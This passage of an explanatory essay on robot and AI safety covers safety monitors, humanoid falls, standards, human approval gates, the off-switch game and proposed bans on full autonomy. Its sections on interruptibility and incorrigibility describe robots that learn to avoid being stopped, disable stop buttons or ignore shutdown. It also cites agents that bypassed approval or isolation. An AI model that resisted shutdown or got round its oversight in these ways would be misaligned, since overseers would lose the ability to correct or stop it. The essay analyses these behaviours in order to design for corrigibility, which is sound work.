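Robotics researchers have also built such monitors for experimental machines. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University worried about losing control of Crusher, a robot the university developed for the US Army. One of them, Michael Wagner, told Design World that he and a colleague had put a lot of effort into a stand-alone safety component that they could verify on its own. Because it was separate, they had less reason to fear that the autonomous software would interfere with it.

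### Slowing down before the boundary

The monitor described above lets the robot drive at full speed until the last moment and then brakes hard. A control barrier function slows it gradually. This is a quantity $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the boundary of danger. The controller may do whatever it likes as long as

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach.

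In one dimension, let $h$ be the distance $x$ to a fixed obstacle and let the robot approach at speed $v$. Then $dh/dt = -v$, and the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha x.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the robot may drive at up to 1.5 m/s when it is 0.75 m from the obstacle, 1 m/s at 0.5 m and 0.2 m/s at 0.1 m. If it always drives at the limit, the distance shrinks as $e^{-2t}$, so the robot keeps getting closer but never reaches the obstacle.

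The constant $\alpha$ has to be small enough for the robot's brakes. A robot that follows the limit slows down at a rate of $\alpha v$. With $\alpha = 2$, the warehouse robot would have to brake at 3 m/s² from its top speed, which is the most its brakes can do. With $\alpha = 4$, it could drive at full speed until it was 0.375 m away, but would then have to brake at 6 m/s², twice that maximum.

If the person is moving toward the robot at $v_h$, the two approach each other at $v + v_h$, and the condition becomes $v \le \alpha x - v_h$. With $\alpha = 2$, the robot may move at 1.5 m/s when the person is 1.55 m away, but the limit then falls by 6.2 m/s every second, faster than the robot can brake. With $\alpha$ just below 1, the robot could brake fast enough, but it would start to slow down when the person was still more than 3 m away.

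*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deals with this by basing $h$ on the smallest distance predicted between the robot and the person while the robot brakes, rather than on their current distance. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant until the robot has stopped. People move more irregularly, and the paper relies on the margin $C$ to cover the difference.

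### Where monitors fail

A monitor with wrong measurements can allow dangerous commands. Wagner's team tested one robot program in which the robot's marker sometimes disappeared from the software's map. When that happened, the safety system could not tell that the robot was close to anything, so it did not react. A separate sensor protects against this fault but has its own blind spots. For example, a laser scanner at ankle height will not detect a load hanging at head height.

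The monitor's model of the robot can also be wrong. Suppose a wet floor halves the warehouse robot's braking to 1.5 m/s², and it starts to brake half a metre from a rack. It would have stopped in time on a dry floor, but here it hits the rack at about 0.9 m/s, even though the monitor has done what its designers proved it would do. The rule itself may be incomplete too. Wagner's team found a self-driving algorithm that limited the car's speed when it drove forwards but not when it reversed. A formally verified monitor with that rule would not have limited reversing speed either.

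In some situations, no action is safe. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the barrier condition requires the robot to back away from anyone who walks to within about 1.6 m of it, which it cannot do if a rack is behind it. A robot holding a heavy load over a walkway may be dangerous whether it stops or continues. Designers have to keep the robot out of such positions, perhaps by forbidding the lift until the walkway is empty.

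False alarms are a more common problem. If each robot in a fleet of 500 runs ten checks a second and one check in a million wrongly orders a stop, the fleet makes 18 needless stops an hour. Managers may respond by loosening the limits or turning the monitor off, much as Uber delayed its software's emergency braking.

A monitor also covers only hazards that its designers can express as measurable limits, which is easy for distance, speed and force. A household robot that pours olive oil onto a hot stove may break none of these limits, so preventing that accident requires either a rule about stoves or a person who notices the danger.

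### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Designers of stop circuits and monitors usually assume that a robot without power is safe. A robot arm with its brakes on stays where it is, but a humanoid has to adjust its joints constantly to stay upright. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this difference the "fail-passive gap".

Digit 5, which the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. A fall that lowers its centre of mass by 0.8 m releases about 1,000 joules. In the illustrative force calculation above, the body could absorb less than one joule before the force reached its limit. The robot can also land on someone nearly 2 m away, so standing still does not make it safe for people nearby.

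A humanoid therefore needs a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until it has reached a stable position. This makes the stopping time hard to establish. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* considers a humanoid behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when a person breaks one. ISO 13855 puts the curtain at a distance of at least

$$S = K\,T + C,$$

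where $K$ is 1,600 mm/s for a walking person, $T$ is the total stopping time and $C = 8(d-14)$ mm for a curtain that can detect objects of width $d$. With $d$ at 30 mm, a stopping time of half a second gives 0.93 m. If the robot is in the middle of a step and needs 1.5 seconds, the distance is 2.5 m.

The stopping time, and therefore the safe distance, depends on uncertified balancing software and on where the robot is in its stride. The paper uses the longest stopping time measured, and limits the robot's route and speed because a humanoid may also walk towards the curtain. It does not claim that the complete robot meets the highest safety level, which is reasonable because the robot could later take longer to stop than it did in any measurement.

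In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, David Brandt, the chief technology officer of Universal Robots, makes the broader objection that a typical humanoid has about 200 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and that a system's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. If 200 parts each worked 99.9 per cent of the time and the robot needed all of them, it would work only 82 per cent of the time. Brandt is right that more parts create more ways for a robot to fall, but a well-designed robot can tolerate the loss of a finger joint, and he has an interest in his conclusion because his company sells fixed arms.

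### What makers are doing about falls

Agility Robotics' early attempts to make its Digit robot safe show how a safety device can create a new danger. By the third generation, Digit's only safety function was a remote emergency stop, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if it lost contact with the controller. The company next put a safety controller inside the robot, to take over if the main software had a bug or made a bad decision, and added a category 1 stop for lost communication. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists this controller's safety functions as performance level d. Agility still kept these robots behind barriers.

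Digit 5 is supposed to work without them. It uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby, then walks around them, stops or sits down, and it signals with lights and sounds before it moves. Sitting is sensible because it lowers the robot's body while the motors still work, so the robot has less far to fall. But sitting takes time and depends on the balancing software, so it gives little protection if the power fails in mid-stride.

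Other makers have chosen different solutions.

| Maker | Approach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agility | Detects people and avoids them, stops or sits | Has to detect the person in time and keep its balance |
| Neura Robotics | Tries to recover its balance, then collapses onto itself | A person right beside it may still be in the way |
| Dexmate | Uses a wheeled base with the battery low down | Cannot climb stairs or step over obstacles |
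| Cobot | Uses wheels, walking speed and a weak grip | Can do less heavy work |
| Noble Machines | Sends a legged robot to places too dangerous for people | Protects nobody who has to work beside it |

Wheels are the best of these solutions where the floor allows them, because a low, heavy base stays upright without any software. Mint quotes Dexmate's co-founder as saying that his robot "will not fall". The design does make falls less likely, but a ramp or a collision could still tip the robot over. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

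The case for removing the barriers is mostly about space. Agility's chief business officer told the same publication that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20, presumably in feet. Those enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 m². His objection fairly applies the fourth premise, but it does not show that the robots are safe enough without walls.

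Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if they hurt nobody in that time, we could conclude from the $3/n$ rule only that they injure someone less often than about once every 22,000 hours. Earlier models had to work behind barriers, so their record is also weak evidence of how Digit 5 will behave in a crowded aisle.

### Separate or closely linked safety systems

Agility's earlier controller followed the traditional approach of using a separate safety system that does little except stop the machine. In June 2026, the chip company NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a system that "unifies AI compute and safety", and Agility was the first company to use it. Amit Goel of NVIDIA told Mint that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to exchange information often and in much more detail.

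Linking the safety monitor to the robot's perception and control software can reduce needless stops. A separate monitor that measures only distance cannot distinguish someone walking past in the next aisle from someone about to collide with the robot. A system that knows where people are and how they are standing can keep working in the first case and sit down in the second. The link is almost unavoidable for a humanoid, because a safety system that ignores the balance controller may itself cause a fall.

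Safety systems that share components can share faults. Suppose the main controller fails to detect one person in 1,000. With an independent monitor that has the same miss rate, both systems would miss only one person in a million. But if both use the same image model, they miss the same people, and the rate stays at one in 1,000.

Digit 5 combines the two approaches. An NVIDIA computer runs the software that detects people, and a separate safety controller triggers the robot's response if someone comes too close. The controller protects against bad decisions by the main software, but it cannot respond to a person that no sensor or model has detected. It adds more protection if it has its own, simpler way of detecting people, such as a laser scanner.

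A more cautious design would let the main software make the safety system keep a greater distance or stop earlier, but never reduce its margins below a fixed minimum. This would preserve much of the benefit of linking the two systems and let engineers verify the minimum separately. However, the robot would sometimes stop when a system with more information would have continued.

There is still little independent evidence on the linked approach. NVIDIA's laboratory helps companies prepare for certification, but outside bodies such as the German testing company TÜV Rheinland must issue the final certificates. NVIDIA sells the system and so has an interest in its laboratory's results, although the American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the laboratory. Agility supports measuring how often AI models fail at safety tasks and checking them after deployment, since their performance can drift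 as conditions change.

### Standards and law in late 2026

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, replaces the 2011 edition. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers its installation and use. Part 2, which ISO (2025) published in February 2025, incorporates the rules of ISO/TS 15066 for robots working near people. The formula for protective separation is now in a binding annex, while the method for measuring force and pressure is in an annex that only gives guidance.

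The new edition also sets limits in proportion to possible harm by dividing robots into two classes. Class I robots are too weak to be a significant hazard, and ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* mentions a new test for the maximum force they can exert. IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machine safety, says the safety controls on Class I robots usually need only performance level b. Class II covers all other industrial robots, almost certainly including the 90 kg warehouse robot, and keeps the stricter requirements.

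Robots that have to balance will get a separate standard, ISO 25785-1. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, aiming to publish around May 2028. Because experts could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, the standard will cover any industrial mobile robot that may fall when it loses power, including four-legged ones. Agility is helping to write it, which brings in practical experience but also gives the company influence over rules its own products will have to meet.

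Such standards are voluntary, but customers and regulators often insist on them. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, about 16 months before ISO 25785-1 is due. Agility plans to expand in Europe early in 2027, give some customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of the year, and put it on general sale by the end of the year. The company expects the robot to carry the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. Agility will have to show that Digit 5 meets them without a finished international standard for robots that balance. If the robot's learned software for detecting people counts as a safety component under the regulation, an outside body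 will have to assess it first.

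## When a robot should ask for approval or accept being switched off

A safety monitor limits a robot from outside the software that makes its decisions. Designers can also build limits into that software, so that the robot asks for approval before it does something dangerous and stops when someone tells it to. These limits can cover harms that a monitor cannot easily measure, such as pouring oil onto a hot stove. But they depend on software that may be malfunctioning, so the robot still needs a separate way to be stopped. It also needs a person to answer its requests in time. Many of Waymo's driverless cars did not get timely answers during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

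### Which actions need approval

A robot that asked for approval before every action would be little better than a remote-controlled one. Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow: the consequence of an action, whether people can reverse it, how urgent it is, whether anyone can check the result, and how exposed it is to attackers. He wrote them for AI models that build and test software, but the first three also work well for the warehouse robot.

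| Action | Worst likely harm | Can workers undo it? | Is there time to ask? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for a person in the aisle | A late delivery | Yes | No | Act freely |
| Use the next shelf when the right one is full | A misplaced box | Yes | Yes | Act freely and record it |
| Drive down an aisle | A collision | Not if it hurts someone | Only before entering | Depends on the situation |
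| Lift a heavy load over a walkway | The load falls on someone | No | Yes | Ask first |
| Restack a collapsed shelf | The rack topples | No | Yes | Ask first |

The first two actions are on a list of reversible, low-harm actions that the robot may take without asking. Listing the permitted actions is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because an action that nobody thought of then needs approval by default.

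Actions that are harmless one at a time can add up to something dangerous. A robot that takes boxes off the bottom shelf one by one can leave a rack top-heavy, and 20 robots that each put down one box can block a fire exit. The owner also needs limits on totals, such as how much weight the robots may move from one rack before a person checks the rack.

The robot needs approval for the last two actions. It stops in a position it can hold safely, then sends the shift leader a picture of the shelf and a description of its plan. If the shift leader agrees, the robot checks that nothing has changed before it starts, since someone may have walked under the load. If nobody answers, it needs a safe default, such as putting the load down and leaving the aisle.

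An approval requirement fails if the robot's software does not recognise that an action needs approval. For example, a robot that must ask before lifting a load over a walkway would not ask if its image model mistook the walkway for empty floor. A separate device that blocks any lift above a certain height until it receives an approval code would not depend on the image model. Software agents also need approval controls that are separate from the agent, because an agent that inherits an engineer's permissions, as Amazon's Kiro did, can bypass the approval step.

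Driving down an aisle is harder to classify, because the danger depends on who is there and the condition of the floor. The robot could drive at full speed in an empty aisle, at half speed with a supervisor watching when people are nearby, and only with approval when the floor is wet. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend switching between kinds of oversight in this way. For crises, they also describe "human-in-command" oversight, in which people set the machine's goals, its safety limits and the point at which it must refer a decision to them, and the machine acts only within those limits. Setting the limits beforehand makes sense because, as they also note, people under stress make more mistakes and cope less well with complexity.

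A robot should switch to a narrower mode automatically, on a simple signal such as one from a moisture sensor, but it should need a person's agreement to return to the wider mode. This is because lifting a restriction too early can hurt someone, while keeping a needless one usually only wastes time.

### What waiting for approval is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch it off.

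Suppose the warehouse robot wants to restack a collapsed shelf. This is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, because the rack may be damaged and the robot cannot tell. Acting at once is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1.$$

If the shift leader always judges correctly, the robot restacks the sound racks and leaves the damaged ones alone. Waiting is then worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$, which is 6 more than acting and 7 more than switching off.

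Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove that if the person always judges correctly, waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because the decision gives the robot information about whether the action is good, and free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off.

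Real supervisors make mistakes. If the shift leader wrongly refuses a good action or wrongly allows a bad one with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.7 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.3 \times 20\,e = 7 - 13e.$$

This is more than 1 when $e$ is below $6/13$, about 0.46. If the shift leader decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 0.5, halfway between the values of acting and switching off, because a random decision gives the robot no information about the rack.

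Waiting also takes time. If the delay costs $d$, waiting beats acting only when

$$d < 6 - 13e.$$

If the shift leader is wrong one time in ten, the robot should wait when the delay loses less than 4.7 units of value. If each minute of delay loses one unit, the limit is a little under five minutes.

This threshold may seem lenient, because a person who is wrong 46 per cent of the time is barely better than a coin toss. It becomes much stricter when the robot has good reason to be confident. If the rack is sound with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$, so the robot should wait only for someone who is wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement, so giving the toddler an off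 switch would be irresponsible.

In the formula, the person is equally likely to make either kind of mistake, but people who trust a machine too much mostly err by approving bad actions. If the shift leader approves every good action and a fraction $m$ of the bad ones, waiting is worth $7 - 6m$. When $m$ is 0.8, waiting is worth 2.2, and the gate is worse than no gate if the delay reduces that value by more than 1.2.

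Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot designed to be less certain than its evidence warrants defers to people more but does less useful work. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality.

### Learning without avoiding the off switch

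The off-switch game covers a single decision, but a robot that learns by trial and error makes many, and it may learn from the times people stopped it. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* with a warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, because the outside boxes matter more. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing.

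The robot receives an average reward of 0.5 outdoors and 0.6 indoors, so it learns to stay inside, even though its owner still wants the outside boxes first. By the same process, a robot could learn to avoid the people who stop it or to disable its stop button.

A robot is "safely interruptible" if, in the long run, it chooses as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong achieve this by treating an interruption as a temporary change that the operator forces on the robot's behaviour, rather than as an event in its surroundings. Whether the robot then learns to choose this way depends on its learning rule.

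A common rule called Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. After an action that earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, it moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount for later rewards. The second term is the value of the best action available next, whether or not the operator lets the robot take it. A similar rule, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the robot really takes next. Suppose carrying a box is worth 1 and the operator forces a stop worth 0 half the time. Ignoring the discount, Sarsa's estimate falls to 0.5, while Q-learning's stays at 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa by having it use the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

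The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if the stop button always works. It must therefore ignore some presses, though fewer and fewer as it learns. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the share it ignores after $t$ steps is $c/\ln t$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, the robot would still ignore about 7 per cent of presses after a million steps. A smaller $c$ reduces this, but an emergency stop that sometimes does nothing by design is acceptable only in a simulator or somewhere the robot can't hurt anyone.

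Orseau and Armstrong also say it is unclear whether every learning method can be made safe in this way. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning at once, a situation closer to that of a fleet of 500 robots.

### When the robot's goals are wrong

Orseau and Armstrong assume that designers have given the robot the right rewards, and the off-switch game assumes that the robot's uncertainty about what people want is accurate. If a malfunction makes either assumption false, the guarantee that depends on it no longer applies.

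Suppose a software error makes the restacking robot certain that its plan is worth +10. It then calculates that acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth $10(1-e) - d$, so any chance of human error or any delay makes acting look better. The true values are still 1 for acting and $7 - 13e - d$ for waiting. The error therefore stops the robot from asking the shift leader, who could have caught it.

Carey (2017) made this objection with a more detailed game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL is the theory of cooperation between people and robots that the off-switch game builds on.) The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54.

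The faulty robot always takes the risky action, whatever the person says and however much it learns about their wishes, because both values are greater than 1. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and the action is disastrous, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The remaining cases can add at most 1.9, so people would do better not to use the robot.

An off switch that the robot can choose to ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot's software gives it no reason to obey. If the designers instead hard-code the robots to shut down on command, the person can ask for the safe action and switch off any robot that does something else. The average result rises to 0.9, because the nine working robots each score 1 and the faulty one scores 0.

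This works only if the robot can't avoid the switch. Carey considers a robot that can reach the same result another way, and finds that two obvious remedies fail.

- The designers could reward the robot for shutting down. The faulty robot then shuts down when asked, but a working one shuts down too, and nobody gets any work out of either.
- The designers could compensate the robot for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down, so that it is indifferent. If avoiding the switch costs it even slightly more, it accepts being switched off. If avoiding the switch brings a slight gain, perhaps because it can reuse the switch's parts, it avoids it.

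Checking the robot's model against people's behaviour can also miss the error. Suppose its software treats "put the box down" and "drop the box" as the same action. The robot would always predict correctly that workers choose this action, so it would pass the check, but it would then drop every box.

Carey's game is a constructed example, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. But it is enough to refute the claim that uncertainty about human preferences makes a robot accept being switched off, because that claim has to hold even when the software is wrong. A suitably uncertain robot will still ask for help in many cases where an overconfident one would not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the study of errors in the robot's model for later work.

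*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether it is desirable or a flaw that an uncertain robot may eventually stop deferring. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward can meet all the usual conditions for accepting shutdown in every setting where the robot can tamper with its rewards. It proposes separate safety goals that strictly outrank the task, as in Asimov's laws as written, rather than competing drives like those that left Speedy circling the pool. This approach reduces what designers have to get right, but an error in one of the safety goals could still disable it.

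Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, simple module, ideally one that engineers can verify, and that it should work even when the rest of the software is badly wrong. For a physical robot, a hard-wired emergency stop comes close to this, because it works regardless of the value the software assigns to continuing to run.

A robot could still avoid a separate stop control. If the warehouse's only stop buttons are on the walls, a robot could learn to stay in the aisles without them. The owner can put a button on every robot and also make each robot stop when it loses a radio signal, so that it can't avoid being stopped by moving out of range. This would not suit a humanoid robot, which might fall over when stopped.

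### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they also sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. That day its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up and some cars stopped in the road to wait.

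Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the people who answer the cars' requests for help send advice rather than drive, and the car normally then continues by itself. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that about 70 people are on duty at any time for Waymo's whole fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 per person. Seventy people may be plenty on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at the same moment.

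*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (ABC7 San Francisco) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, describes this as more than 1,500 cars, but the number of cars was probably lower because one car can stop several times. Waymo also told the state regulator that it cannot be certain a car needed remote help at every stop where it received some, so the count of nearly 1,600 is an upper limit on the stops caused by waiting for approval.

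At least three of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Messages quoted in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) show that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5.46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine. The company paused its service at 6 p.m. City staff had trouble reaching Waymo by ordinary means. One waited on hold for nearly an hour, according to a city official's testimony in Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

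In the off-switch game, a model of whether a robot should let a person switch it off, stopping has a value of 0. Stopping a self-driving car in front of a fire engine has a value far below 0, so the car's designers can't treat waiting as the safe choice everywhere. A car that asks for approval and gets no answer needs a harmless place to wait, usually the side of the road.

### Why approval queues grow suddenly

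The warehouse could have the same problem. Suppose its shift leader takes an average of 20 seconds to answer a request, and the 500 robots together send 100 requests an hour at random times. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 25 seconds. At 171 requests an hour, the shift leader is busy 95 per cent of the time and the average wait rises to more than six minutes, which is longer than the robot in the earlier example should wait.

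If the lights fail and all 500 robots request approval at once, the last one waits nearly three hours. Averages from ordinary days don't predict this, because a single event causes all the requests. A shared fault also affects many robots at once, but here each robot may be working exactly as designed.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the government should require backup remote staff for such emergencies. CBS News reports that the mobile network also failed, cutting cars off from the company. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, said that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, but that regulation required one. Unlike Cummings, he said that less human interference would be safer.

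Waymo blames the backlog rather than the network, but these accounts don't show how many stops each caused. Riggs's point is stronger if the network was the main cause, since extra staff can't help a car that has no connection. But cars that can pull over by themselves still need people to answer questions the cars can't resolve, so Cummings's proposal is useful too.

A company can also reduce the number of questions by letting one answer cover every robot in the same situation. For example, staff could tell them all, "The lights are out, so use your own lamps and drive at half speed." This would clear the warehouse's queue in 20 seconds, but a wrong answer would affect all 500 robots. The order of answers also matters. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others. Staff who deal with each car separately may free one that still has nowhere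 to go.

Waymo chose to give its cars more autonomy, saying it was updating them with information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is reasonable because there is a simple rule for crossing dark junctions, and the cars had already followed it thousands of times. It gives less assurance that they can handle other kinds of emergency. The robotics expert Philip Koopman told Cyprus Mail that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

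Later events support his concern. Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide rules on driverless cars in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). In November, the cars held up traffic during floods. On 23 November, as more storms approached, the company suspended its whole San Francisco service indefinitely, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026). The suspension kept cars from getting stuck on the road while waiting for an answer, but it also meant nobody could use them.

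## Whether full autonomy should be forbidden

A ban on full autonomy would involve the same trade-off as Waymo's suspension of its San Francisco service, but on a much larger scale. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the fourth premise of the argument for limits, that keeping a person able to intervene prevents enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks. Because this can vary from machine to machine, a ban makes sense only if the premise holds for nearly every machine in the banned class, or if regulators cannot reliably identify the exceptions.

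A robot vacuum cleaner in an empty flat is an obvious exception to a ban on full autonomy. People who want a ban therefore usually define full autonomy as more than the absence of a supervisor, or ask to ban only fully autonomous weapons.

### A ban on agents that write their own code

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2025) sorts AI agents into five levels by how much of a program the AI model controls.

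| Level | What the model controls | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises the day's deliveries |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends a damaged box to repairs or to returns |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Chooses which robot fetches a box, and from which shelf |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Restacks a shelf using movements that engineers programmed |
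| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes and runs a new program for moving its arms |

Under this definition, an agent can be fully autonomous even with a human in the loop. For example, an agent is still at the highest level of autonomy if a programmer reads and approves each program before the agent runs it.

Their argument has four main premises.

1. People give up more control at each higher level.
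2. The more control people give up, the greater the risk to people.
3. An agent that writes and runs its own code can get around the limits people set for it.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify this risk.

The first premise follows largely from how the scale was built. The evidence for the second is a collection of statements about agents from product marketing, research and news reports, sorted under 14 values such as privacy, accuracy and safety. This method is good at finding ways for an agent to do harm. For example, steps that are safe individually can combine into something dangerous, and an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. But the method doesn't measure how often these harms occur or how much worse they get at each level of the scale.

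The third premise has better support. At the first four levels, developers control what code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such a block in a way no developer foresaw. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though they were supposed to be isolated.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Mitchell and colleagues find that more autonomy can increase the benefits as well as the risks for five of the 14 values, including efficiency and assistance to users. They may be right that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance, but they do not show in detail what people would lose by stopping at the fourth level.

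They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. The incident is strong evidence for requiring human approval before a nuclear launch, because nobody can undo a launch and the officers had independent information to check, but it is weak evidence for banning agents that write code. The warning computers wrote no code and had no AI model, so they would not reach the lowest level of the scale. Their error was dangerous because it could have led people to launch nuclear weapons.

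### Code or reach

The harm an agent can do depends on what it can reach. Let $D_{\text{in}}$ be the harm a failing agent can do within its limits, $D_{\text{out}}$ the harm it can do if it gets past them, and $q$ the probability that a failure gets past them. The expected harm of a failure is then

$$(1-q)\,D_{\text{in}} + q\,D_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose a coding agent works in a sealed computer, where a failure does 1 unit of harm, but a failure that gets out could do 10,000. If one failure in 1,000 gets out, the expected harm per failure is about 11 units, nearly all of it from escapes. If only one in a million gets out, the expected harm falls to about 1.01 units. Now suppose a router, the second-lowest level, chooses between "wait" and "launch" for a missile. It never exceeds its limits, but a wrong choice does 10,000 units of harm.

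The ability to write code therefore matters mainly because it can raise $q$. A ban based on code alone would forbid the sealed agent and allow the router. Such a ban has a practical advantage, because it is easier for an inspector to check whether an agent can run new code than to list everything the agent might reach. But the ban would also cover an agent that writes a ten-line script to draw a chart.

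Mitchell and colleagues sometimes use a narrower definition, under which a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". A ban using that definition would allow a coding agent confined to a sealed computer. The researchers also call for new ways to verify that agents cannot override the constraints people set. If engineers developed them, the main reason for forbidding agents to write code would disappear.

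### A ban on agents that choose their own goals

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use a scale with only three levels. An AI at the first level pursues goals that people set, at the second it also adapts to changes around it, and at the third it develops its own goals. They call an AI fully autonomous if it is at the third level and lacks "responsible human oversight". A coding agent that does only what its user asks is not fully autonomous by this definition, but it is by Mitchell and colleagues' broader one.

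In one respect, a rule is better based on an agent's goals than on its code, because an agent that replaces its goal may stop doing anything its owner wants. But goals, like code, don't show how much harm an agent could do. Adewumi and colleagues themselves say that a weapon at the second level could threaten humanity's existence without responsible oversight.

They give 12 arguments, which range from existential threats and reward hacking (scoring well in unintended ways) to job losses and people's blind trust in machines. Some of the evidence is weak. For example, they point to a sharp rise in AI incidents reported in the media from February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch. The use of AI and journalists' interest in it also grew then, so the count doesn't show that AI became more dangerous per use. The count also doesn't separate fully autonomous systems from the rest.

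They reject any time limit on their position because some of their arguments do not depend on the current state of technology. That seems right about job losses, which would probably increase as machines improved. But several of their other arguments could stop applying as technology changes. For example, they say a safe way to eliminate bias is unlikely "as long as current paradigms" remain in use, which leaves open what should happen if those paradigms change.

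The proposed remedy is also vague. It leaves developers to decide what responsible oversight means in each case, so a company could claim to comply by hiring a supervisor who has no time to intervene.

### What American policy requires of autonomous weapons

Weapons are a hard case for both sides because both mistakes and delays can kill people. They also need a different definition of autonomy, since the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles in search of radars, neither writes code nor chooses its own goals. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input, which covers the Harpy.

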